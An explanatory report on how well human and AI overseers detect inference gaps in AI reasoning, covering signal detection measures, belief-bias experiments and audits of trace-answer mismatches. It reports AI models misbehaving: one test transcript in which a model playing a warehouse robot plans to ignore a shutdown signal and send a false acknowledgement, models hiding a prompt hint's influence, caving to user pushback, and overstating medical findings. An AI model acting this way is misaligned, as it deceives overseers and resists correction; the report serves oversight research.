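# Can overseers catch AI explanations whose conclusions do not follow from their reasoning?

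## What it means for a conclusion not to follow, and how detection is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write out reasons as well as answers. Before answering, a model may produce a long working text, which researchers call its chain of thought or reasoning trace. It may also write an explanation, which gives readers reasons that support the answer, whether or not those reasons played any part in producing it. People read both to decide how far to trust an AI system. Doing so well takes a fairly narrow skill, noticing when the stated reasons do not support the conclusion or support it less strongly than the wording implies.

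### Who reads AI reasoning

An overseer is a person who judges an AI's output in order to train it, approve it or raise an alarm. Much of this work happens during training, when human raters compare or score a model's answers and developers adjust the model toward the answers raters prefer. A rater who accepts a bad argument therefore helps teach the model to produce more like it. Other overseers monitor models as they run, reading their traces for signs of cheating or of plans the developers would forbid. In a newer, still largely experimental arrangement, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges the debate.

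People find some of these judgments hard. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related items, including transcripts that might contain lies and plans that might be unsafe. Without assistance, panels of three raters got 62.5% of the items right by plurality vote, and an AI model got 65.3%. The researchers chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so these figures do not describe oversight in general.

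The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, treats the reliability of human supervision as an open research question. AISI's *Cognitive Science* is one part of the research agenda for The Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million for work on controlling and aligning AI. It begins with the systematic errors of human raters, whose odd prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots can all enter the training signal. Random errors tend to cancel when developers pool many judgments, but if nearly every rater overlooks the same flaw in an AI's answer, pooling does not correct the error and training rewards the flaw.

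Many of the questions on AISI's list are basic but still open. AISI asks whether more time to reflect improves raters' judgments enough to justify collecting fewer of them. Non-experts can sometimes judge a human expert's trustworthiness from tone, confidence or crispness, and AISI asks whether AI text carries similar signals. It also asks whether a person can tell which copy of a model is right when one points out flaws in the other's argument. In earlier OpenAI studies with human debaters, AISI notes, dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or with arguments whose flaws were hard to find. AISI also notes that auditors who check suspicious activity will find almost all of it fine, and that people find it difficult to keep paying attention while they wait for a rare failure.

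*AI alignment is a human problem*, an AISI paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, argues that human judgments enter at every stage of alignment training, from curating data to auditing finished systems, yet their cognitive and social properties remain "strikingly under-examined". The paper lists five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgment, plural and contested values, limited attention and throughput, limited counterfactual reasoning, and verification limited by the overseer's own expertise. Contested values have little to do with whether a conclusion follows, but the other four plausibly affect whether a reader notices when it doesn't. The reader has to reach the faulty step, avoid accepting the conclusion just because it is agreeable, imagine how the reasons could hold while the conclusion fails, and know enough to see that this could happen.

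Later work may not expose the errors that overseers miss in time to prevent harm. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that individual scientists have often judged badly, and that their fields recovered because others built on the mistaken ideas and found that they failed. With a dangerous AI system, an overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy the system before anyone found the error.

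### When a conclusion follows

Deductive validity is the strictest standard for whether a conclusion follows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* calls a deductive argument valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. An argument can be valid with false premises, as in "All toasters are made of gold, and all golden things are time-travel devices, so all toasters are time-travel devices." A true conclusion does not make an argument valid. For example, all popes live at the Vatican, and John Paul II lived there, but it does not follow that he was a pope, because a gardener could live there too. A valid argument with true premises is called sound.

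The pope argument is the more instructive one for oversight because every statement in it was true when its author wrote it. A reader who fact-checks each statement will find nothing wrong. To find the flaw, the reader has to check whether the conclusion follows from the other statements.

Most reasoning that overseers read is meant to support its conclusion without proving it. Seeing many white swans, for example, gives some reason to expect that the next swan will be white, although it could be black. Philosophers call such arguments inductive, and they vary in strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* describes one reading on which an inductive argument is stronger the more its premises raise the probability of its conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* explains that the border between the two kinds of argument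 is less clear than textbooks suggest. Some philosophers would drop the division and ask only how well an argument meets a given standard.

That approach suits overseers, who can hold each conclusion to the strength claimed for it. An inference gap is any case where the stated reasons do not support the conclusion, or support it less strongly than claimed. An invalid argument has an inference gap if its author presents it as proof, but the same premises may be enough to show that the conclusion is probably true.

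### One small trial and four conclusions

Suppose an AI summarises a small drug trial in which 6 of 20 patients improved on the drug and 4 of 20 improved on placebo, an inactive pill. The summary states both counts correctly.

In the first version the AI goes on, "Slightly more patients improved on the drug, but a difference this small could easily be chance, so the trial does not show that the drug works." This conclusion is sound and suitably cautious. Suppose the drug does nothing and the same ten patients would have improved on either pill. If the researchers split all 40 patients at random into two groups of 20, six or more of those ten would land in the drug group about 36% of the time.

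A second version gives the same counts but ends with "More patients improved on the placebo." The counts directly contradict this conclusion. A reader can notice the contradiction without knowing any statistics, by comparing the last line with the ones above it.

The third version reads: "Six of 20 improved on the drug and 4 of 20 on placebo, so more of these 20 patients improved on the drug than would have improved on the hospital's current treatment." The trial compared the drug with a placebo, so the conclusion follows only with an unstated premise, that fewer than six of those patients would have improved on the current treatment. Nothing in the text contradicts the conclusion, so to catch the gap a reader has to notice that the premise is missing. A reader who already believes the premise may supply it without noticing.

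In the fourth version, the AI concludes, "The drug certainly works." The direction of the inference is reasonable, since the result leans slightly toward the drug, but the result doesn't justify the word "certainly". Even if a trial of 5,000 patients later confirmed the claim, the data from these 40 patients would still not have justified it.

An inference gap also differs from a false premise. If 16 patients had improved on the drug and the AI had copied the number as 6, the first version would contain a factual error but no faulty inference. Checking the counts against the hospital's records would catch that error but not the inference gap in the fourth version.

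### Agreement with the trace, and the real cause of the answer

When a model writes a reasoning trace before it answers, the answer is consistent if it agrees with what the trace concluded. Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, counts an answer as consistent if a reader can follow a line of thought from the reasoning to the output. Neither hedging nor weighing several options before settling on one makes a transcript inconsistent. A person or another AI model can check consistency from the text alone.

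Consistency between an answer and its reasoning doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct or that the reasoning is sound. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, gives one example of a wrong answer that matches its reasoning and one of a right answer that does not. A consistent answer can also repeat an unsupported conclusion from its reasoning trace. If the trace moves from the trial's counts to "so the drug certainly works" and the answer repeats the phrase, the two agree even though the inference within the trace doesn't follow.

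Faithfulness means that the written reasoning reflects what caused the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes it as a path in which the prompt shapes the written reasoning, which then shapes the answer. In an unfaithful case, something in the prompt affects the answer without going through the written reasoning.

To demonstrate unfaithfulness, researchers usually ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt that a particular answer is right. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) that models frequently base their answers on such a hint without mentioning it in their traces. In the drug trial, a line in the prompt about the sponsor's high hopes might move the answer from "the trial does not settle it" to "the drug probably works", while the trace discusses only the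 two extra patients who improved. That trace is consistent with the answer but unfaithful. A reader who sees only the second run can't know that the model answered differently without the hint.

A trace can also be faithful when the model's answer contradicts the trace's conclusion. For example, a trace might say early on "the answer is A", then find a mistake and conclude "so it is B", after which the model answers A. If deleting the early line changes the answer to B, that line caused the model to answer A. The trace is faithful in this respect because it includes the cause of the answer.

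Only an intervention on the model can settle such questions. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists several. Researchers can ask for the answer without any reasoning and see whether it stays the same, insert mistakes into the trace and see whether the answer changes, reword the trace while keeping its meaning, or replace it with filler. An overseer with only a finished transcript can judge whether the answer matches the trace and whether the reasons support the conclusion, but cannot run these tests.

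Papers use the words "consistency" and "faithfulness" differently. In *FACT-E* (2026), "consistency" is the estimated probability that a chain of reasoning leads to the correct answer, and "faithfulness" concerns the correctness of the steps and the logical links between them. The study of image-and-text models uses the heading "Faithfulness Evaluation" for a test of whether the answer agrees with the trace. Faithfulness scores from different papers can therefore be almost unrelated.

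### Measuring whether readers notice

Suppose researchers give a reader 100 explanations in random order, 50 with an inference gap and 50 without, and ask the reader to flag the ones with a gap. The hit rate is the share of the 50 explanations with a gap that the reader flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the other 50 that the reader flags.

The test needs sound arguments as well as bad ones, because a reader who objects to everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of bad arguments. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives the similar example of a memory test that contains only faces the participant has already seen. Someone with no memory at all could say "yes" every time and score 100%.

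Signal detection theory is the standard way of dealing with this problem. It assumes that each explanation leaves the reader with some impression of how flawed it is. Flawed ones leave a stronger impression on average, but the impressions vary and the two groups overlap. The reader flags an item when the impression passes a threshold, or criterion. A low criterion produces many hits and many false alarms, and a high one produces few of either. This general readiness to say "flawed" or "fine", whatever the item, is response bias. Sensitivity is how well the reader tells flawed items from sound ones, separately from that readiness, and researchers usually measure it with d′ ("d-prime"):

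d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z takes a proportion and returns the point on the standard bell curve, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that has that proportion of the area to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the mean, so z(0.50) is 0; z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A reader with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% therefore has a d′ of about 2, which means that the reader's average impressions of flawed and sound items lie about two standard deviations apart. A d′ of 0 means that the reader cannot tell flawed items from sound ones.

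Here are four invented readers. The second and third have the same rates as two participants in Wixted's memory example.

| Reader | Flawed items flagged (of 50) | Sound items flagged (of 50) | Overall accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0 |
| Balanced | 42 | 8 | 84% | 2.0 |
| Quick to flag | 49 | 25 | 74% | 2.1 |
| Slow to flag | 25 | 1 | 74% | 2.1 |

The first reader has a perfect hit rate but no sensitivity, because the flags don't distinguish flawed explanations from sound ones. The formula can't be applied directly here because z(1) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to each count of flagged and unflagged explanations. Both rates are then 50.5 out of 51, so their z values are equal and the difference is 0. Any reader whose two rates match also scores 0, including one who flags items by tossing a coin.

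The other three readers are about equally good at telling flawed explanations from sound ones, although the balanced reader would have much higher overall accuracy. Their results as overseers would still differ greatly. The slow-to-flag reader, for example, misses half the flawed explanations despite a d′ of 2.1.

Knowing whether overseers miss flaws because of low sensitivity or response bias helps in choosing a remedy. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The cause is usually a change in response bias, and remedies for that would fail if the cause were declining sensitivity. Similarly, an overseer who is only reluctant to object may just need different instructions, but one whose sensitivity, measured by d′, is near zero needs training, more time or outside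 help. The paper also explains that d′ is free of response bias only if the impressions from flawed items and from sound items each follow a bell curve, and the two curves are equally wide. Researchers can test these assumptions with graded ratings, but not with yes-or-no answers.

Shi and colleagues' results show why both rates matter. On detailed unsafe plans, unassisted panels were right 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for panels with two different kinds of AI assistance. On safe plans, assisted panels were more accurate. Assisted panels therefore had fewer hits and fewer false alarms, as one would expect if assisted raters had become more willing to call any plan safe. Their sensitivity may also have changed, but the fall in hits alone cannot show whether it did. The records also do not establish that Shi and colleagues assigned raters to the conditions at random, so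 the difference may not be due to the assistance.

In real oversight, most of what an auditor reads is sound, which creates a problem that a balanced test hides. Suppose 10 of 1,000 traces contain an inference gap, so that someone who flagged nothing would be right 99% of the time. The balanced reader from the table would catch about 8 of the 10 but would also flag about 158 of the 990 sound traces, so only about one flag in 20 would point to a real flaw.

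## How often AI conclusions part from the reasoning above them

The 1% rate in that example was made up. Audits of real model output report rates from well under 1% to more than 70%, depending largely on what the auditors count. The lowest figures come from searches for open contradictions between a reasoning trace and its answer. The highest come from comparisons of AI summaries with the scientific papers they summarise, where the summary's conclusion is usually right in direction but overstated.

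### Traces that disagree with their answers

Santano built a scanner, an AI model with detailed instructions, to check whether answers agree with the reasoning traces above them. The instructions list six kinds of inconsistency. Reasoning is absent if the text contains only a preamble or a restatement of the question, and perfunctory if it is too thin to have produced such a specific answer. It is contradictory if it points in incompatible directions, and confused if it never builds toward a conclusion. In a reversal, the trace ends by favouring one answer but the model gives another. In an abandonment, the answer ignores specific considerations raised in the trace.

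To test the scanner, Santano assembled 60 transcripts from a safety evaluation about self-preservation, power-seeking and deception. The consistent transcripts were real and unedited. Santano made the inconsistent ones by altering real transcripts. In one altered transcript, a model plays a warehouse robot that receives a shutdown signal for a pointless software update. In its trace, the model decides to ignore the signal and perhaps send a false acknowledgement. Santano changed the model's answer to "I must shut down now."

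Santano tried three models as the scanner. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, found 71% of all the planted mismatches, and 96% of what it flagged was a planted mismatch. But it identified none of the five contradictory traces as contradictory, though it may have flagged some of them under another label. This is a serious weakness, because comparing the trace's last line with the answer won't reveal such a contradiction. The scanner also doesn't look for missing steps, the most common kind of error in model reasoning.

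The scanner correctly passed all 15 consistent transcripts, but a scanner that wrongly flags a tenth of consistent transcripts would do the same about one time in five. If the scanner flags a low percentage of real transcripts, some of those flags could therefore be false alarms.

Santano then ran the scanner on real transcripts from three models. On open-ended moral questions about unfamiliar entities, it flagged 0.9% of transcripts from DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.0% from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% from gpt-oss-120b. On multiple-choice questions about the models' own nature and situation, the rates ran from 2% to 26%, with the highest for Gemini on questions about which stage of AI development a given text came from. The scanner flagged 0% for all three models on a test of harmful behaviour in a simulated company, but that test supplied only one sample.

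The 26% is hard to take at face value. Google's interface returned only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, and the most common complaint about those transcripts was that the reasoning was perfunctory. A summary will look thinner than the original. Many of DeepSeek's flags were for absent reasoning, which leaves a reader no argument to find fault with. In one that Santano reproduces, the transcript had no reasoning trace at all.

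Reversals are closer to what an overseer would hope to catch, though the scanner found fewer of them. In one, Gemini first took some software build files for pretraining data, the text from which a model initially learns. It then decided that the question looked like part of an evaluation, but still answered "pretraining". Other flags are debatable. When a user asked whether to speed up drilling that would probably kill any organisms nearby, gpt-oss-120b reasoned that it should refuse, that it could add some general remarks on ethics, and that it would write "a brief refusal". It then wrote one, but the scanner labeled this an abandonment because the general remarks were missing.

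*Beg to Differ* (2025), a study of mismatches between reasoning and answers in several languages, also found mostly low rates. When the models' final answers were right, most mismatch rates for individual subjects were in the low single digits, although a few exceeded 8%.

### When users push back

Mismatches make up a much larger share of models' errors under pressure. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models questions and then challenged each answer eight times. The challenges included doubt, appeals to experts or consensus, and suggested wrong answers, but never new evidence. When a model's first answer was right, the researchers found the first round in which it gave a wrong one and checked whether its reasoning trace in that round still reached the right answer.

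For Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the trace was still correct in 50.7% of 67 first flips on general-knowledge multiple-choice questions, 50.0% of 40 flips on a second multiple-choice set, and 32% of 25 flips on arithmetic word problems. One question was about where tonsillar tissue is commonly found. After the user wrote only "Are you sure?", the trace returned to the correct option, C, but the model told the user that the answer was D.

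Li and colleagues think that arithmetic leaves less room for such a split because the answer is the last step of the reasoning. If the trace ends with "12 × 4 = 48", the model only has to copy the 48. In the tonsil question, the trace contains several possible answers, and the model must still pick one for its reply. The option letters don't seem to cause the split, since the rate was 55.1% when the researchers removed the options and asked for short written answers. However, with only 25 flips, the 95% confidence interval for arithmetic runs from 17% to 52%, so the apparent difference could be due to chance.

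Flips were also fairly uncommon. Qwen's answers flipped on 12% of the general-knowledge questions, so a correct trace accompanied a first wrong answer on only about 6%. Switching off the model's reasoning mode cut the share of flips with a correct trace from 50.7% to 12.8%, and Li and colleagues conclude that a separate reasoning stage creates the gap. But with reasoning off, the model flipped on 30% of questions, so the share of all questions where a correct trace accompanied a first wrong answer fell only from about 6% to about 4%. Reasoning also made the answers considerably more stable.

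Qwen3-32B also judged what each trace concluded, so it may have found conclusions that weren't there. As a check, Li and colleagues gave 100 of the split cases to GPT-4o, which agreed on 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and disagreed on one. Some of these traces are evidently less decisive than the tonsil example.

An overseer who can see the trace can catch a mismatch like this without knowing any anatomy, while a user who sees only the final reply cannot. It is harder to know whether to trust the trace or the answer. When Li and colleagues had the model rewrite mismatched answers to fit the trace, the rewriting did harm in 56% of cases on the general-knowledge set and corrected an error in only 13%. Their explanation is that a trace written under pressure also contains the wrong option the user has been pushing, and the rewritten answer often adopts that option instead.

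### The same reasons for opposite answers

A reasoning trace can be consistent with the model's answer and still give it almost no support. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked models factual questions while showing them a document with a wrong answer. For questions on obscure subjects, he compared two set-ups. In one, the model had already answered and the user then reported a source that disagreed. In the other, the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, the same model accepted the document's claim in one set-up and rejected it in the other.

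The reasoning hardly changed. On a standard measure of text similarity, pairs of traces with opposite answers scored 0.784 on average, compared with 0.817 for pairs with the same answer and 0.140 for traces on unrelated questions. For a question about Tsutomu Seki's occupation, the document called him a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 partly accepted this in the first set-up and rejected it in the second. Both times it stated that Seki was a Japanese amateur astronomer who had helped discover Comet Ikeya–Seki in 1965 and taught guitar.

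The same reasons cannot support both answers. If a set of facts makes a claim 80% likely to be true, it makes the claim 20% likely to be false, so no set of facts can make both the claim and its denial probable. At least one of the answers must depend on something else or have no basis. When Claude went along with the document, its answer depended on a suggestion that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician. The details about astronomy and guitar lessons take up most of the text and make the answer look well informed, but they don't support that suggestion.

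However, Jeripity Venkata's method probably exaggerates the problem. Before comparing the traces, he removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", which may have contained the actual reasons. For example, a source's description of Seki as a politician is at least weak evidence that Seki is one. The similarity score can also stay high when two texts share most of their facts but differ in one decisive sentence. GPT-4o did not fit the pattern. Its traces contained specific facts in one set-up and admissions of ignorance in the other. The remaining models had 3 to 13 pairs each, too few to say much about any one of them.

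Checking these traces for consistency would have flagged almost none of them. Of 2,263 responses that followed the document, Jeripity Venkata confirmed only one (0.04%) whose trace had concluded that the document was wrong. A reader with a single transcript can't compare it with one that reaches the opposite answer, but can imagine that answer in its place and ask whether any of the reasoning would have to change. A causal test on the model would be needed to find out whether the recited facts helped produce the answer.

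### Conclusions that claim too much

The conclusion in the "certainly works" version of the drug-trial summary was stronger than its reasoning supported, and such overstatements seem to be much more common than outright reversals. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original abstracts or articles. They looked for summaries that turned findings about particular patients into claims about a whole category, past tense into present, or descriptions into recommendations. One abstract reported that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

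Broad conclusions were 26 to 73 percentage points more common in summaries by ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 70B and DeepSeek than in the medical abstracts they summarized, depending on the model and the prompt. With Claude models, they ranged from one point less common to 20 points more common. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries experts wrote for medical readers. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with simply asking for a summary.

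Some of these changes are not inference gaps. One summary changed a finding that coffee "did not" cause significantly more early heartbeats into a claim that it "does not", which many readers would accept. Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries with the original wording and did not judge whether the evidence justified a broader claim. *SciZoom* (2026) used a looser test, which a summary could easily pass while failing Peters and Chin-Yee's. Human raters judged whether AI-written statements of a paper's contributions had support in the paper, and found 91.7% fully supported and none unsupported.

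A summary that matches a paper's abstract exactly may also overstate the finding, because the abstract itself can overstate it. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an AI model rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different places. Outside the social sciences and humanities, abstracts tended to make stronger claims than the discussion sections of the same papers.

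Readers can't easily notice any of this. In the drug-trial example, the patient counts were directly above the word "certainly". But when a summary omits the 26 weeks and the comparison with placebo, nothing on the page conflicts with its conclusion, so the reader would have to go back to the paper.

Most of the newer models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested did worse than the older ones, but later studies found more mixed results. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, posed questions drawn from systematic reviews of medical research, with "yes", "no" and "no evidence" as the possible answers. When "no evidence" was correct, GPT-5 chose it only 37% of the time. Asked whether an operation to fix the shoulder blade improves arm function in people with muscular dystrophy, it acknowledged that there were no randomised trials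 and that all the data were observational, and then answered "yes". A reader who knows how little such data can prove could notice the gap between the reasoning and the answer. The answer key was also imperfect, since GPT-4o wrote it and human reviewers endorsed only about 85% of the items they checked.

Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high to propose updates to a German lymphoma guideline. Both often described modest effects as "practice-changing", and Gemini in particular presented early-phase results as standard care. The study covered only one guideline, however, and *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reported more reassuring results. All the models it tested came close to the experts when rating the strength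 of evidence in papers on microbes and cancer, though Gemini 2.5 was slightly more lenient and GPT-5 slightly stricter. The shoulder-blade answer suggests that GPT-5 may be better at grading evidence on request than at limiting its own conclusions to match.

One possible cause of the overstatement is that AI models judge broad claims to be more convincing than people do. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated scientific conclusions higher than both laypeople and experts did, including broad claims without a qualifier such as "some" or "most".

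### What moves the rate

The effect of answer format on the scanner's results evidently depends on the model. Santano suspects that format explains much of the variation, because a model that only has to produce a letter may choose it without relying on its reasoning. The scanner flagged under 1% of DeepSeek's open-ended transcripts and 12% to 17% of its multiple-choice ones, which fits this idea. The pattern was reversed for gpt-oss-120b, with 10% flagged on the open-ended questions and 2% to 7% on multiple choice.

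The measured rate of mismatches depends on which ones the task allows and which ones the definition counts. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, gave AI agents a version of the marshmallow test, in which they could take a small reward now or wait for a larger one. The researchers collected 13,780 rationales from agents that gave in, and a simple rule flagged any rationale that contained both a phrase in favour of waiting and a phrase in favour of eating. It flagged 0.43% of the quarter with the fewest connectives such as "because" and "although", and 1.89% of the quarter with the most. The rule would miss contradictions that were worded differently. It could also flag "I should wait, but I'll eat it", which describes giving in to temptation and needn't be a contradiction.

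The choice of labeller matters too. Given the same instructions and 60 transcripts, Santano's three candidate scanners found 71%, 63% and 39% of the planted mismatches. AI judges can do better on simpler comparisons. In *AutoRubric* (2025), a judge looked for cases where a model's reasoning about an image led to one answer but the model stated another. A manual check of 100 of its verdicts found that it caught more than 85% of the mismatches and that more than 90% of its flags were correct.

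Human labellers agree well when the rule is concrete. Peters and Chin-Yee's coders looked for features such as verb tense and missing quantifiers, and their agreement was between 0.79 and 0.95 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The raters in *SciZoom* judged how well a text supported a claim, which is much closer to an overseer's job. Their agreement was 0.50, and every disagreement was over whether the support was full or partial.

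## How well people judge arguments in psychology experiments

When the raters in *SciZoom* disagreed about whether a text fully supported a claim, no proof could settle who was right. Psychologists often avoid this problem by using syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion, because logic determines whether the conclusion follows. The best-known result of these experiments is belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable.

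### True conclusions that do not follow

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 24 undergraduates short passages on subjects such as police dogs and smoking. Each passage contained two premises, and the students had to decide whether a conclusion followed. The instructions told them to treat everything in the passage as true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. Without the surrounding prose, one of the arguments went roughly like this:

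- Nothing addictive is cheap.
- Some cigarettes are cheap.
- So some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The conclusion is true, but the premises don't establish it. If expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things and some cigarettes were cheap, both premises would hold, but the conclusion would be false because every addictive thing would be a cigarette. The premises do prove that some cigarettes (the cheap ones) are not addictive, which hardly anyone believes.

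Evans and colleagues swapped the terms around to produce valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. They then ran two more experiments with some changes to the set-up. The table gives the percentage of conclusions that students accepted.

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
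| Second (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Third (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted 92% of the believable conclusions, whether or not those conclusions followed from the premises. Validity affected acceptance only when the conclusion was hard to believe.

The later experiments ruled out some simple explanations. In the second, students who saw only the premises and the conclusion did about as well as those who read full passages, so the students had not simply lost track of the premises in the prose. In the third, the instructions stressed, and repeated at the end, that students should say "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed. The students still accepted two-thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

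Evans and colleagues also recorded most of the students explaining their answers or thinking aloud. Students who accepted a valid argument despite its unbelievable conclusion tended to mention both premises, while those who rejected it tended to bring in irrelevant information. When students did not mention the premises, validity had little effect on their answers. The recordings can't show whether the students were describing how they had decided or justifying a decision they had already made.

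One explanation the paper offers is that people accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree. Another is that people check every argument but misunderstand what "necessarily follows" requires. The invalid conclusions in these experiments never contradicted the premises, so a student might have thought it was enough for a conclusion to be true and consistent with the premises. A reader with that standard could also accept the drug-trial summary's claim about the hospital's current treatment.

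### Worse judgment or a lower bar

According to the first explanation of belief bias and most later theories, people are worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when they find the conclusion believable. Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) argued that this is wrong. *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, 2017) reports their finding that believability changed people's response bias, making them more willing to call any argument valid, but did not change their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

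Part of the dispute is about how to calculate reasoning ability. Psychologists had measured it by subtracting the acceptance rate for invalid arguments from the rate for valid ones, but a change in the reader's threshold alone can change this gap. For example, the balanced and quick-to-flag readers in the first section's table have almost the same d′ but gaps of 68 and 48 percentage points.

The difference in the 1983 figures remains when d′ is used, however. If a rejection counts as a flag, students in the second experiment flagged 34% of invalid arguments and 14% of valid ones when the conclusions were believable, which gives a d′ of about 0.7. When the conclusions were unbelievable, they flagged 87% of invalid arguments and 38% of valid ones, for a d′ of about 1.4. In the third experiment, d′ was about 0.9 for believable conclusions and 1.6 for unbelievable ones.

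These values assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, which yes-or-no answers can't confirm. The percentages also pool many students, and pooling people with different thresholds makes them look less sensitive than they are. Suppose one reader flags 84% of flawed arguments and 50% of sound ones, and another flags 50% and 16%. Each has a d′ of about 1, but their average rates, 67% and 33%, give a d′ of only 0.88.

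Dube and colleagues therefore asked people how confident they were in each answer, so that each level of confidence could serve as a separate threshold. The threshold is strict if only the most confident "valid" answers count as acceptances, and it loosens as less confident answers count too. At each threshold, researchers plot the share of valid arguments accepted against the share of invalid ones accepted. If people are equally sensitive in two conditions, the points for both fall on the same curve, and a more lenient threshold moves the points along it. The points for believable and unbelievable conclusions fell on roughly the same curve.

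In their reply, Klauer and Kellen (2011) argued that the curve becomes a straight line when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", as they did in most earlier experiments, and a straight line is closer to the assumption behind the older measures. They also noted that a single curve does not prove that the threshold moved. A believable conclusion might make every argument seem stronger, valid or not, without moving the reader's threshold, and the plot would look the same.

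Stephens and colleagues tried to test whether believable conclusions make arguments seem stronger or lead people to set a lower threshold for accepting them. In one experiment, 38 students judged a mixture of arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. In another, 40 students saw only believable conclusions and 39 saw only unbelievable ones. The researchers reasoned that if believability only makes arguments seem stronger, each group in the second experiment should adjust its threshold to the arguments it saw, and the two groups should accept similar numbers. The belief bias was equivalent in both experiments, so they concluded that people set a lower threshold for believable arguments. They defended the same view in *Belief bias is response bias* (2019). But the test works only if people adjust their thresholds to the arguments they see. If students kept a fixed threshold, believable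 conclusions would have produced the same result by making arguments seem stronger.

Dube and colleagues seem to have been right about the average reader. Across 22 studies in which 993 people judged syllogisms and rated their confidence, the believability of a conclusion had no general effect on how well people told valid arguments from invalid ones. The two bell curves were also about equally wide, so the gap in the 1983 figures has no clear explanation. Chance, pooling or a real difference in those students could each account for part of it.

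The effect of believability on accuracy varies. In *The SDT model of belief bias*, Trippas, Handley and Verde found that believability affected accuracy on complex syllogisms but not on simple ones. According to *The neural correlates of belief bias*, that research also found an effect on accuracy among people with higher cognitive ability and when people had unlimited time to decide. In one sample, 182 people had also answered three trick questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Those who got at least one right had a d′ of about 1.4 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.9 for believable ones. Those who got none right scored about 0.5 for both. A plausible explanation is that better reasoners work harder on conclusions they doubt, while weaker reasoners don't check the logic much in either case.

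Hiring cleverer overseers may not solve the problem. The stronger reasoners were better overall at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, but they lost more of that ability when they agreed with the conclusion. *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (Robison and Unsworth, 2016) also found that people with greater working memory capacity were no less prone to the bias.

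Asking readers to pick the valid argument from a pair may help more, because they don't need the threshold for acceptance that they would need when judging one argument at a time. Trippas, Verde and Handley gave people this kind of choice in *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*. They found no belief bias when people could compare the two syllogisms side by side, but an effect appeared when people could see only one set of premises at a time. Overseers who compare two long AI explanations may be closer to the second case, because they can't take in both at once.

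### Arguments people care about

When an argument is about politics, readers have opinions to defend. Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues gave liberals and conservatives syllogisms with political conclusions in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning* (2019). Both groups had trouble recognising valid arguments against their own views and invalid arguments in favour of them.

Most political arguments, unlike syllogisms, offer evidence that makes a conclusion more or less likely, and readers have to judge how much. Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, asked 152 Americans how true they thought eight claims were, on subjects such as abortion, fracking and gun control. The participants then used a six-point scale to rate the quality of one 75-word argument on each subject. Some of the arguments gave good evidence, some contradicted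 themselves, and some relied on the endorsement of a politician, celebrity or organisation.

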